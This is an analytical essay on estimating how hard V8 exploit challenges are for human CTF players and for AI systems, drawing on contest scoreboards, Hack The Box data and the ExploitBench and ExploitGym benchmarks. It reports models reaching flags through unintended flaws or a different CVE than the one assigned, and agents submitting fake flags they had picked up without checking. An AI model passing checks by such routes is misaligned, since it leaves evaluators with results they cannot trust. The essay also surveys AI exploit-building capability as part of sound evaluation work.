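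Contest authors, however, often leave the defences out. *UTCTF2025*, a write-up of a planted-bug challenge from 2025, notes that the build options switch off the V8 sandbox. MIP was apparently built without it too, because tlsbollei's exploit overwrites a kind of full memory address that the sandbox would have replaced. In 2022, pzread turned off the WebAssembly protection for Google's d8 challenge. Many of these challenges therefore resemble the V8 of 2020 more than the V8 in a current browser. The task in such contests has probably become easier for regular players, even though exploiting Chrome itself has become harder.

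Other changes to V8 have helped attackers by accident. In 2020 V8 began to store many memory addresses in four bytes instead of eight to save space. This change gave the OmniTmizer contestant some fixed values he could hardcode in his exploit. MIP's bug also depends on the change, because the faulty function reads eight bytes where V8 now stores two four-byte addresses.

### How a deadline hides improvement

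The OmniTmizer contestant's unfinished attempts at earlier V8 challenges are censored data, since they show only that he needed more time than he had. He credits other people's blog posts for his eventual success, and he must also have learned from the failures. His time on OmniTmizer excludes all of that preparation.

Censoring has an odd effect when a whole field improves in this way. Suppose that 40 teams each spend 24 hours on a V8 challenge, and that most teams need between 0.4 and 2.5 times the typical time to solve it. The table below uses invented figures to show how the results change as practice reduces the typical time. The averages are geometric means.

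| Typical time needed | Teams that finish | Average time of teams that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 2 | 16.6 hours |
| 60 hours | 6 | 14.8 hours |
| 30 hours | 16 | 12.5 hours |
| 15 hours | 28 | 9.5 hours |

From the top row to the bottom, the task comes to take one-eighth as long, but the average recorded time falls by only 43%. Practice speeds up the teams that would have finished anyway, but it also lets slower teams finish when they used to run out of time, and their times raise the average. An evaluator who looked only at solvers' times would miss most of the improvement.

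The solve count has the opposite weakness, as it is too sensitive to changes in solve time when most teams are close to running out of time. A single good write-up could then halve the typical time and nearly triple the count, as between the second and third rows. If the organisers left the V8 sandbox on and the typical time doubled again, the count would fall just as sharply. A jump from 6 solves to 16 may therefore come from a fairly ordinary change in how long the task takes.

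### First solve times on 423 Hack The Box machines

No V8 series is long enough to measure this drift. The nearest substitute comes from Hack The Box, a training company that regularly releases practice computers, called machines, for players to break into. *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses first solve times for 423 machines released between March 2017 and October 2025. Each machine has two such times, one for the first foothold and one for full control. The model is a straight line through the logarithms of the times:

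    ln(minutes) = a + b × (release date in years)

For full control, b is about −0.18, which means times fell by 16.5% a year. Foothold times fell by 16.0% a year. Both trends are very unlikely to be due to chance, but release date explains only 12% of the variation for full control and 9% for the foothold, so it is little help in predicting the time for a given machine.

The paper then compares machines from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The medians for full control fell at all four difficulty levels. The last column of this table converts each fall into a yearly rate, using the 4.3 years or so between the midpoints of the two periods:

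| Level | Before | After | Fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 54.8 minutes | 28.9 minutes | 47% | 14% |
| Medium | 106.0 minutes | 72.5 minutes | 32% | 9% |
| Hard | 261.1 minutes | 191.1 minutes | 27% | 7% |
| Insane | 926.6 minutes | 302.5 minutes | 67% | 23% |

*The Death of the CTF* treats these falls as a step down after language models arrived, but they are weak evidence of any acceleration. A steady fall of 16.5% a year would produce a drop of about 54% between the midpoints of the two periods. Only the Insane machines had a larger drop, and there were just 15 of them in the later period. A better test would fit the line to the earlier machines alone and check whether the later ones fall below it.

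The data also can't separate the effect of AI from other explanations, such as a growing number of players, which shortens first solve times even if nobody gets faster. The paper argues that extra players would speed up every level equally, whereas the fall in solve times grows with difficulty. But in its figures, the fall shrinks from Easy to Hard and then jumps at Insane.

Published write-ups are another possible explanation for the faster times. According to the paper, write-ups should mostly help players gain a foothold, but the step from there to full control sped up more. However, players also learn standard techniques for that step from write-ups. On Medium machines, times fell by 61% for Windows and 12% for Linux. The paper suggests that Windows attacks follow better-documented, more repeatable patterns, which would help a person who had studied them as well as an AI system.

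Most Hack The Box machines are also very different from V8 challenges. An Easy machine takes half an hour to solve, and breaking into one usually means chaining several known weaknesses rather than building one long exploit. A 16% yearly fall is a reason to expect human solve times to drift, but it should not be used to adjust figures for V8 challenges.

### The break in 2026

The Hack The Box data end in October 2025, just before the change that players describe as decisive. In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a player from a leading international team writes that around the release of GPT-4, AI systems began to solve many medium challenges from a single prompt, but few hard ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, according to the same player, AI agents solved nearly all medium challenges and some hard ones. Teams could start one agent per challenge, wait an hour and then work on whatever was left.

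At BSidesSF, an on-site contest of mostly easy and medium challenges, only one team came close to solving everything in 2025. A year later 16 teams did, and every challenge had at least 25 solves. In Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a player who came fifth playing alone in 2025 estimates that he would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. He saw agents solve difficult exploitation challenges that he thinks would almost certainly have gone unsolved the year before.

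The best figures come from picoCTF, whose organisers at Carnegie Mellon University have six years of records. *Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median first solve of a hard challenge came about 40 minutes after the contest opened in 2024 and 2025, and 5 minutes after it opened in 2026. The share of the field that solved hard challenges rose from 5–7% to over 18%. The top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so they differed only in speed.

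picoCTF doesn't record who used AI, so Kearns and colleagues argue by elimination. They say the challenges were as hard as before, and that leaked flags would have caused late bursts of solves among weaker teams, not fast solves at the top. They also reject an influx of talented players, because newcomers did better in 2026 while players who returned after 2023 improved their rank less often than earlier returners had. This last argument is weak. Rank is relative, so strong newcomers would push returning players down whatever the reason for their strength.

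The speed of the change is better evidence of AI help. First solve times at picoCTF fell eightfold in a single year, which would take more than eleven years at the rate in the Hack The Box study. Write-ups and a growing number of competitors don't normally shorten solve times that quickly.

Contests for company teams show a different pattern. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that the median solve came 1,564 minutes into the event in 2024, 978 in 2025 and 827 in 2026. Most of that drop came before 2026, but the number of teams that solved every challenge rose only from 2 to 3 in 2025, then to 15 in 2026. The set of challenges changed each year, and Hack The Box says the data can't isolate a single cause.

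AI has also made wrong flags, one of the few records of failure, less reliable. They were always a poor record of human attempts, and now they may not come from an attempt at the challenge. At picoCTF 2026, some agents picked up fake flags from websites and submitted them without anyone checking.

### Did V8 challenges hold out longer?

AI help probably affected solve data for hard challenges later than for easy ones. Without hints, the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved only Cybench's quickest tasks. Include Security reports that AI gave major help with only two challenges at DEF CON in August 2025. Even in spring 2026, AI couldn't solve most challenges at DEF CON or hxp by itself. Players from a top team told the company that AI still struggled with challenges deep in the internals of software, especially badly documented parts. V8 has extensive internals, though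 the usual second half of a V8 exploit is very well documented.

*i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* describes how the security firm Hacktron got a Chrome exploit from Claude Opus in spring 2026. It took 22 sessions, 27 failed approaches and guidance from someone who knew the subject. Lee and Brumley's tests show that a stronger model, not yet public, could exploit many real V8 bugs. Bugs planted in d8 are often easier to exploit than real ones, since the patch shows the flaw and the V8 sandbox may be off. A public model that struggled with Chrome in spring 2026 might therefore well have solved MIP.

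A single cut-off date for all scoreboards would therefore be wrong for many challenges. This is a rough guide for open contests without controls on AI:

| Date of contest | Easy and medium challenges | Hard V8 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | Human baseline | Human baseline |
| November 2022 to autumn 2025 | Increasingly doubtful | Mostly human work |
| Late 2025 to spring 2026 | Not a human baseline | Doubtful, especially for simple planted bugs in d8 |
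| After spring 2026 | Not a human baseline | Not a human baseline unless the solvers' methods are known |

The boundaries could easily be off by several months. For an important challenge, an evaluator could test the AI models that were public at the time. If the models fail repeatedly, the solves were probably mostly human work, although a specialist using AI could have done more than the AI alone. This test gets harder to run as companies withdraw old models.

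People still did most of the work on hard V8 challenges between November 2022 and autumn 2025. But scoreboard times for hard challenges may have stopped being comparable with older ones before AI could solve those challenges, because it could already solve easier ones. Include Security reports that ChatGPT solved easy challenges at BSidesSF in 2025, which left players free to concentrate on the valuable ones. Suppose a team's V8 specialist used to spend ten hours on other challenges before starting on V8, like the r3kapig player who lost a day to OCR. If AI handles those challenges, the specialist can start ten hours earlier. Even without AI working on it, the V8 challenge then gets an earlier first solve, and perhaps more solves, although the specialist spends just as long on it.

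Solve counts could also fall for reasons unrelated to difficulty if V8 specialists stop entering. *The CTF scene is dead* reports that many strong teams now play less or with fewer people, and that PlaidCTF no longer runs.

### Rules, disclosure and human-only contests

AI bans are hard to enforce in online CTFs. Chess sites can look for computer help in the moves of a game, as *The Death of the CTF* points out, but a CTF platform records only the flag and when it was submitted. Organisers can ask suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions, but a careful cheater can study the solution beforehand. *The CTF scene is dead* says that players ignore such bans and that organisers can hardly enforce them at open online events.

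Other contests allow AI and ask teams to declare it. At Hack The Box's 2026 contest for companies, 54 teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents. These accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags, and 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one such account. People with ordinary accounts could also have used AI, so its true share may be higher. *The Death of the CTF* recommends a voluntary "Solved with AI" box that players tick when they submit a flag, which would at least let evaluators see AI use declared for individual solves.

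For a contest in November 2025, Hack The Box separately registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams for the same 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Counts like these can serve as a human baseline if the human-only teams did not use AI. Cheating would matter most for the hardest challenges, where one false declaration among four solves would change the count by a quarter.

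The small solve counts for V8 challenges also make them easier to check. Organisers could have spoken to all nine teams that solved MIP, whereas they can't interview the hundreds that solve an easy challenge. In half an hour, each team could have said who worked on it, for how long, with what AI help and by which route. Those answers would have been more informative than the solve count, and would have shown whether five teams used a shortcut.

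On-site contests offer the best chance of enforcing limits on AI use, because organisers can watch the players. Kearns and colleagues expect meaningful comparison to shift towards such local events. But the leading teams at BSidesSF ran fully automated systems even though it was on site. tlsbollei's account of the ZeroDays finals doesn't mention AI, so MIP's nine solves can't be counted as human results just because the finals were on site.

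OtterSec suggests live contests without AI, in which players share their screens and the fastest wins. These would record working time as well as the result, as an expert timing study does. They suit short tasks, though, because few players would share a screen for the 14 hours that Google's d8 may have taken. OtterSec also describes steeper scoring, used at KalmarCTF and LakeCTF, where one hard challenge that AI can't solve may decide the winner. This gives specialists a stronger reason to try the V8 challenge, so its solve count would come closer to measuring difficulty, although players could still use AI.

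A well-supervised contest would again produce human solve data, but under different conditions from those of 2019. Players would have had years of write-ups and courses to study, and some would have learned V8 with an AI tutor. Their results would be a baseline for people trained in 2026 and working without AI, which is the relevant comparison for a current AI system. They would not measure how long oob-v8 took someone who had no detailed guide.

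## ExploitBench and ExploitGym: ranking V8 bugs without a scoreboard

Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, test whether AI agents can exploit real V8 bugs. Neither reports how long a person took to exploit any of the bugs, but their results can still be used to rank bugs by how far AI systems get with them. Every system attempts every bug, which avoids one weakness of CTF solve counts. It is unknown whether people would find the same bugs hard.

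### ExploitBench's five stages

Lee and Brumley gave each AI system three runs of 300 turns on each of the 41 bugs, with the fix supplied and the V8 sandbox switched on. A system's result combines everything it achieved in any of its runs. The 16 capabilities that the grading software checks for fall into five stages. The last two columns show how many bugs Mythos Preview and the best of eight public models took to each stage in the main test:

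| Stage | Capabilities | What the system has to show | Mythos Preview | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the code | 2 | It can run the code that the fix changed | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the bug | 3 | The vulnerable V8 crashes or behaves differently from the fixed one | 37 | 27 |
| Control inside the sandbox | 4 | It can read, write or forge objects in V8's own memory | 35 | 16 |
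| Escaping the sandbox | 5 | It can find, read or write memory elsewhere in the program | 21 | 2 |
| Taking over | 2 | It can redirect the program or run its own code | 18 | 1 |

Mythos Preview ran its own code on all 18 bugs in the last row. GPT-5.5, the only public model in that row, redirected the program on one bug but didn't run its own code, so none of the eight public models did. When Lee and Brumley replaced their standard test software with OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.5 completed an exploit for that bug.

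The only outside sign of difficulty in ExploitBench is v8CTF's $10,000 reward, which is the same for all 41 bugs and so doesn't show which are harder.

Many of the bug fixes include a test that goes some way towards triggering the bug, and Lee and Brumley left those tests in. Some bugs may therefore look easier for AI because V8's developers published a more helpful test.

### Graded stages as a measure of difficulty

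One system achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. No system did on the other 23, so a CTF scoreboard would show zero solves for all of them. The stages still separate these 23. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on three, gained control inside it on another 14 and did not gain control on the remaining six.

The stages also show that the hard part of an exploit is escaping the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside the sandbox on 16 bugs but never escaped it. GPT-5.5 gained control on 13 and escaped on two. madStacks, who won the first v8CTF reward, also found the escape much harder than the work inside the sandbox. People and AI systems may therefore find the same stage hard, but they could still differ on which bugs are hard.

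The number of capabilities is a poor measure of effort. Escaping the sandbox can earn five of the 16, while running code, the goal of the exercise, earns only one. Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their averages rise much more slowly. Mythos Preview first reached the changed code after an average of 63 turns, gained some control inside the sandbox after 139 and began to escape after 206. Each average leaves out the runs that never reached that stage, so the later stages probably look quicker than they are, as they do in METR's averages for human tasks.

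The 300-turn limit probably prevented Mythos Preview from succeeding in some runs. Its escapes took 206 turns on average, with a standard deviation of 67, so a somewhat slower run would have hit the limit. More turns might not have helped the public models much, since their failures did not cluster at the limit.

Luck also affects which bugs a model solves. In a second test, the software prompted systems that got stuck or stopped early, and Mythos Preview reached code execution on 16 bugs, compared with 18 in the first. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the results, reports 21 different bugs across the two tests, so the model solved only 13 in both. A ranking based on one test would misplace some of the other eight, even for the same model.

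### ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks, 185 of them on V8 and the rest on the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. By default, a system gets a bug-triggering input but not the fix. It has two hours to run its own code and retrieve a flag, and AI judges then check that it used the intended bug. The main test switches off the V8 sandbox and the random placement of memory.

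Under these conditions, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of the V8 bugs, GPT-5.5 27 and GPT-5.4 15. No other model exploited more than three. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with both defences on, the three totals fell to 17, 3 and 0. Ranking the bugs by AI success would give a different order depending on the defences.

ExploitGym's only substitute for human times is whether an attempt succeeded within the time limit. Failures are also harder to interpret than in a CTF, whose author normally has a solution. Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every bug, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible to exploit. The 147 V8 bugs that Mythos Preview failed to exploit may therefore include some that are very hard, some that needed more than two hours, and some that are impossible to exploit.

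The choice of bugs greatly affects the results. Lee and Brumley consider ExploitGym's test without defences roughly equivalent to ExploitBench's middle stage, control inside the sandbox. Mythos Preview reached that stage on 85% of ExploitBench's bugs but solved only 21% of ExploitGym's V8 tasks. It had three runs per bug in ExploitBench and one in ExploitGym, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. ExploitBench's bugs came from a list of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated testing.

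ExploitGym also had unintended solutions. Across 898 tasks, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended bug for only 157. Sometimes a system found a more useful flaw near the intended one, and sometimes it rejected the intended bug as unusable and looked elsewhere. As with Google's d8 challenge, counting every flag would make some of the intended bugs look easier to exploit than they were.

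### Bug class as a predictor

In ExploitBench, the part of V8 that a bug affected largely predicted how far the weaker models got. Several public models gained control inside the sandbox using WebAssembly type confusions (bugs that make V8 treat one type of data as another), but none did so using a compiler bug.

Lee and Brumley attribute this to the reasoning each class of bug requires. WebAssembly has a small type system, and the relevant code is close together. A compiler bug can depend on the order of several optimisation steps and on when V8 decides to compile a function. Compiler bugs also tend to produce wrong machine code without an immediate crash, so the grading software may miss some that a system has triggered.

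Lee and Brumley conclude that bug class hardly mattered for Mythos Preview. Its 18 successes consist of six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs that they assign to the compiler family and nine from a "historical" group. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The historical group is apparently defined by age, so the breakdown doesn't give a class for half of the successes. The compiler family apparently includes a bug in V8's interpreter, which is not a compiler. The counts of six and three also mean little without the total number of bugs in each class.

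It isn't clear that people find compiler bugs harder than WebAssembly ones. Zellic's well-practised researchers made almost immediate progress with a compiler bug, though that was a single case. The public models of May 2026 gained no control inside the sandbox with bugs of this kind.

ExploitGym sorts its V8 bugs by whether people or automated testing found them. AI systems succeeded more often with the bugs people had reported. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs that are more serious and clearly useful to an attacker. If so, the difference mostly reflects whether a bug can be exploited at all and is weak evidence of how many hours an exploit would take.

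### What changed by September 2026

The public models caught up within four months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. Under OpenAI's scoring, that means code execution on all 41 bugs in at least one of five attempts. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the bugs in training, so it built a new set. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the set contains 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed more recently. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the scores next to those of OpenAI's previous model:

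| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 bugs | 78.5% | 100.0% |
| New V8 bugs, June to August 2026 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, all targets | 30.3% | 42.4% |

These scores aren't directly comparable to the May results because OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks and limited how much text a model could produce instead of how long it could run. The 39% score on the 20 new bugs is presumably an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 is 7.8, not a whole number.

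GPT-6 Astra gets the same result on every ExploitBench bug, so success rates can no longer rank the bugs for that model. An evaluator could instead compare how many turns or how much text each exploit took, but prior knowledge would distort those measures too. The drop from 100% to 39% suggests that familiarity matters, though the newer bugs may also be harder or V8's defences better.

Some of the 100% also comes from exploiting bugs other than the assigned ones. In the task for CVE-2023-6702, Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different one, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to get code execution. ExploitBench's scoring gives full marks for this, but ExploitGym's judges should reject it. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during the test on new bugs, so even there code execution does not prove that the listed bug was easy.

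### A route that two researchers had rejected

The best-known comparison between Mythos Preview and human experts also concerns CVE-2023-6702. Published human exploits for the bug worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, first author of the ExploitBench paper, had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the researcher who wrote the original v8CTF exploit. Cheng and colleagues quote him as saying that they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out the same plan and produced an exploit that worked almost every time. According to Lee, no public information about the technique existed.

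The two researchers were well qualified to make this judgement. One had exploited this bug, and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* credits Lee with reporting more than 20 browser vulnerabilities. The case shows that experts can misjudge what an AI system will be able to do.

It doesn't show that they misjudged how hard the route was for people. They apparently never tried it and had little reason to, since an easier exploit already existed and had presumably met v8CTF's reliability rule. A route can be feasible but not worth a week of a specialist's time. They had also rejected only that route, not the bug itself, which at least one of them knew was exploitable.

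One case also can't show how often experts are wrong. Lee chose it after reading the transcripts because it was surprising, and nobody would have written up a bug that went as the experts expected. In a fair test, several specialists would predict the result for every bug before any AI system attempted it. Irregular could add such a prediction to its SOLVE questionnaire with little extra work.

Two more cases support the same conclusion. David Brumley writes for Bugcrowd, the security company where he also works, that Mythos Preview built the first exploit for CVE-2024-7965 that runs on ordinary PC processors, which the original reporters had not managed. It also reproduced CVE-2024-0519, which Lee says human researchers had failed to do for over a year. A year of failure is stronger evidence that a bug is hard for humans than a rejected plan is, although nobody knows how many hours those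 researchers spent on it.

Brumley puts Mythos Preview at the level of a well-trained specialist, below the very best people with deep V8 experience. Even if that is right, a specialist and an AI system could solve the same number of bugs but find different ones hard. Astra's failure with CVE-2023-6702 suggests that AI systems also differ from each other in which bugs they find hard. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks than Mythos Preview overall, but it solved at least 26 that Mythos Preview did not.

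### Does human difficulty predict AI difficulty?

Suppose that specialists had worked on all 41 ExploitBench bugs under the same conditions as the AI systems, and that their working times were known. An evaluator could pair each of the 18 bugs that Mythos Preview solved in the main test with each of the 23 that it didn't. In how many of these 414 pairs did the solved bug take people less time? If human difficulty had nothing to do with AI difficulty, the expected share would be half, and chance would usually keep it within this range:

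    0.5 ± 1.96 × √((18 + 23 + 1) / (12 × 18 × 23)) = 0.5 ± 0.18

A share of 80% would therefore be a clear positive answer, meaning that the bugs that defeated the model were mostly those that took people longest. A share near 50% would be a negative answer, in that any relationship would be too weak to be of much use. A share of 60% would be inconclusive. The method needs only the order of the human times, so bugs that no specialist finished could count as longer than all the others.

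A positive answer should also hold within each bug class. If people took longer on compiler bugs than on WebAssembly bugs, as the public models did, the overall share could be high even if human times were useless for ranking two compiler bugs.

No human times exist for this test. Published exploits are a poor substitute, because whether one appears, and how soon after the fix, depends so much on who chose to work on the bug.

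Published exploits could also create a false positive. If people tend to exploit the easier bugs first and write about them, AI systems will learn most about those bugs and do better on them, even if difficulty for people and difficulty for AI systems were otherwise unrelated. Half of Mythos Preview's successes came from the historical group, which is consistent with this, though older bugs may just be easier. Lee and Brumley saw the systems draw on general techniques rather than copy known exploits, but they don't rule out memorisation.

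Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that human time predicted AI difficulty well on METR's tasks, which cover a far wider range than V8 bugs do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real hacking targets that Irregular had sorted into difficulty levels. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, so the levels did not predict its results. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite tasks. If those had been no harder for Astra than the Hard ones, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven, so the Elite tasks do seem to be harder for AI too. But these levels are not measured human times, and results for databases and phones may not carry over to V8. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, Brumley similarly warns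 that success on V8 doesn't imply success on web applications.

OpenAI's 20 new bugs would be a better starting point than the original 41. Specialists are less likely to have read about them, and OpenAI chose them because they came after Astra's training data. But the set is internal, so OpenAI would have to share it or recruit the specialists itself. The set is also small, so only a strong relationship would show up. If Astra solved 8 of the 20, chance alone could produce a share anywhere from 24% to 76%. Recording Astra's success rate on each bug over many attempts would help distinguish a bug it nearly always exploits from one it exploited once.

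## Putting V8 solves from different competitions on one scale

Nobody has published specialists' times for a large set of V8 bugs, so for now a ranking by human difficulty has to come from old contests. A contest rarely has more than one or two V8 challenges, so an evaluator who wants to rank ten has to compare solves from contests with different entrants, years and rules. Google CTF and PlaidCTF are good contests to try this with, because both have run for years and attract many of the same strong teams.

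### The record for Google CTF and PlaidCTF

The table lists the V8 challenges identified at the two contests since 2018. "Not found" means that the figure may still exist somewhere.

| Contest | Challenge | Bug | Solves | Points | Teams in the contest | First solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaidCTF 2018 | roll a d8 | N-day | Not found | 350 | Probably over 600 | Not found |
| PlaidCTF 2021 | The False Promise (probably V8) | Not found | Not found | 370 | 530 | Not found |
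| Google CTF 2022 | d8 | Neither planted nor N-day | At least 2 | At most 474 | Not found | Not found |
| Google CTF 2023 | A V8 sandbox challenge | Not found | Not found | Not found | 675 | Not found |
| PlaidCTF 2024 | Maglev (probably V8) | Not found | Not found | 300 | 486 | Not found |

Two of the rows, The False Promise and Maglev, are guesses based on the challenges' names. Promises are a JavaScript feature, and Maglev is one of V8's compilers. CTFtime lists both challenges under exploitation, but neither entry names the target.

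The list is certainly incomplete. CTFtime's *Google CTF organized by the Google Security Team* shows that Google also held finals in 2018 and 2019, and a contest missing from the list may well have had a V8 challenge.

The missing solve count for 2023 may be the easiest to recover. The scoring rule that fits Google's 2022 points also fits Biohazard, a web challenge from 2023 that finished with 14 solves and 333 points. If Google used that rule throughout, the V8 challenge's solve count can be calculated from its final points. PlaidCTF's points appear to be fixed, so they can't be used this way.

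The contests also differed in length. According to pwn.college's *PlaidCTF*, the 2018 event lasted 36 hours, and the 2019 and 2020 events lasted 48. Even a complete record for "roll a d8", from 2018, would need adjusting for the shorter contest.

### Which teams to count

Suppose a V8 challenge ends with eight solves. CTFtime lists 675 teams for Google CTF 2023, so eight solves would be 1.2% of the field. It lists 267 teams for 2024, so eight solves would be 3.0%. Measured by solve rate, the challenge looks two and a half times as hard in 2023, although the same number of teams solved it.

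Most of the 408-team drop in field size comes from teams that were very unlikely to solve a V8 challenge. The number of teams that finished on 50 points, the lowest score on the board, fell by 245, from 293 in 2023 to 48 in 2024.

PlaidCTF 2024 is a more extreme case. Of the 486 teams that CTFtime lists, 317 had a single point, presumably for a free flag that lets players check that the site works. Without that flag, the field would have been about a third as large, but the V8 challenge would have been just as hard.

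The next table compares all teams with those that scored at least 1,000 points:

| Contest | All teams | On the lowest score | With 1,000 points or more | 8 solves as a share of all teams | 8 solves as a share of teams with 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google CTF 2021 | 379 | 149 | 50 | 2.1% | 16% |
| Google CTF 2023 | 675 | 293 | 63 | 1.2% | 13% |
| Google CTF 2024 | 267 | 48 | 43 | 3.0% | 19% |
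| Google CTF 2025 | 276 | 81 | 56 | 2.9% | 14% |
| PlaidCTF 2024 | 486 | 317 | 21 | 1.6% | 38% |

Across the four Google contests, the largest share of all teams is 2.5 times the smallest. With the 1,000-point cut-off, the ratio falls to 1.5. The cut-off is still crude because, under dynamic scoring, 1,000 points don't represent quite the same achievement every year. PlaidCTF's points follow a different system, so its 38% isn't comparable with the rest.

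Any cut-off can also exclude a V8 specialist. According to *Exploiting V8 at openECSC*, a user called rdj was the first to solve openECSC's V8 challenge in 2024. On CTFtime's scoreboard for Google CTF 2021, a team called rdj is 364th with 50 points. They may be different people, or rdj could have learned V8 in the three years between. But a specialist who enters alone, tries one hard challenge and fails would finish about that low.

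The opposite error is probably larger, because many of the 63 teams with 1,000 points in 2023 may have had no V8 specialist, or none who was free that weekend. If 12 teams seriously tried the challenge, eight solves would be a success rate of 67%, and no published total rules that out.

### How a larger field shortens the first solve

The number of attempts affects first solve times too. Suppose n teams start a challenge at the same moment and work independently, and their working times are log-normal, meaning the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. With a median of 8 hours and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithms, about two-thirds of the teams need between 3 and 22 hours.

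The first solve comes later than time t only if every team needs longer than t. If F(t) is the share of teams that would finish within t, then:

    P(first solve later than t) = (1 − F(t))^n

The median first solve time is the t at which this probability is one half:

    F(t) = 1 − (1/2)^(1/n)

For these log-normal times F(t) = Φ(ln(t / 8)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. Solving for t gives:

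    t = 8 × e^z, where Φ(z) = 1 − (1/2)^(1/n)

With 10 teams the right-hand side of the condition is 0.067, so z is −1.50 and the median first solve time is 1.8 hours. With 100 teams it is 0.0069, z is −2.46 and the time is 0.7 hours. The last column of this table shows what happens if teams differ less in speed:

| Teams that try | Median first solve, log standard deviation 1 | Median first solve, log standard deviation 0.5 |
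|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 hours | 8.0 hours |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 10 | 1.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 100 | 0.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

The challenge is equally hard in every row. To estimate the typical time from a first solve, an evaluator needs both the number of teams and the spread of their speeds. If the fastest team needed 3 hours, the typical time with the larger spread is about 9 hours for 5 teams and 27 for 50. With the smaller spread, it is about 5 and 9 hours. The estimate therefore ranges from 5 to 27 hours, before accounting for any other source of error.

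A list of every solve time would help, because the gaps between solves can be used to estimate the spread. The openECSC challenge page has one.

The assumption that everybody starts at once is doubtful for V8. If all ten teams wait ten hours before starting the challenge, the median first solve comes at 11.8 hours instead of 1.8, later than the typical working time. Organisers can also cause delays. In a comment on the 2021 Google scoreboard, a player quoted a notice that the server for one challenge, ABC ARM AND AMD, had changed during the contest and that teams whose exploits had failed should try again. A team may have had a working exploit hours before the server accepted it.

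### Hours and person-hours

If a team of three takes six hours and somebody was working throughout, the labour is between 6 person-hours (if one person did everything) and 18 (if all three worked the whole time).

Average team sizes don't narrow this much. Google CTF (2018) reported over 5,000 players in its 2017 contest and nearly 2,000 teams that captured flags, or roughly 2.5 players per team. tlsbollei counts more than 600 people in more than 150 teams at the 2026 ZeroDays finals, or about four per team. The teams that solve V8 challenges are often among the largest, but most of their members are working on something else. The useful figure is the number of people who worked on the V8 challenge, which only the team knows.

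How much time extra people save depends on the task. For example, a hypothetical V8 exploit might require 3 hours to understand the bug, 4 to gain control inside the V8 sandbox and 5 to escape it. One specialist would need 12 hours. If a teammate works on the escape from the start, the two can finish in 7 hours, though they still spend 12 person-hours. Without the sandbox, the remaining stages mostly have to happen in order, so a second person saves less time.

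Extra people can also try different ideas at once. Three people who work separately are like three small teams in the earlier table, so the first of them would typically finish after 3.5 hours rather than 8. Together they would spend 10.6 person-hours, more than the 8 that one person typically needs, because two of the three efforts contribute nothing. Real teammates waste less effort because they compare notes. For example, a friend steered the second solver of pzread's d8 challenge away from a dead end.

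Forecasts of AI ability can differ in the same way. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures its "hacking horizon" by the time a top professional team of five would need, while METR's horizons use the time of one person. A six-hour task could therefore contain 30 person-hours on the first scale but only six on METR's.

### Comparing contests through shared teams

Instead of adjusting for two different fields, an evaluator can look only at teams that entered both contests. The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch developed for educational tests, makes this precise. It gives each team an ability θ and each challenge a difficulty b, on a common scale:

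    P(team solves challenge) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When θ equals b, a team's chance of success is one half. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each extra logit of difficulty divides a team's odds of success by about 2.7. METR uses the same S-shaped curve to estimate time horizons.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. Separate analyses of two contests therefore produce scales with an unknown offset between them. If teams played in both contests and their ability was the same each time, their results can be used to estimate the offset, a method test designers call linking.

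Suppose that 20 equally able teams enter two contests. Ten of them solve V8 challenge A at the first, and two solve V8 challenge B at the second. The odds are 10 to 10 for A and 2 to 18 for B, so B is harder by:

    ln(10 / 10) − ln(2 / 18) = 2.2 logits

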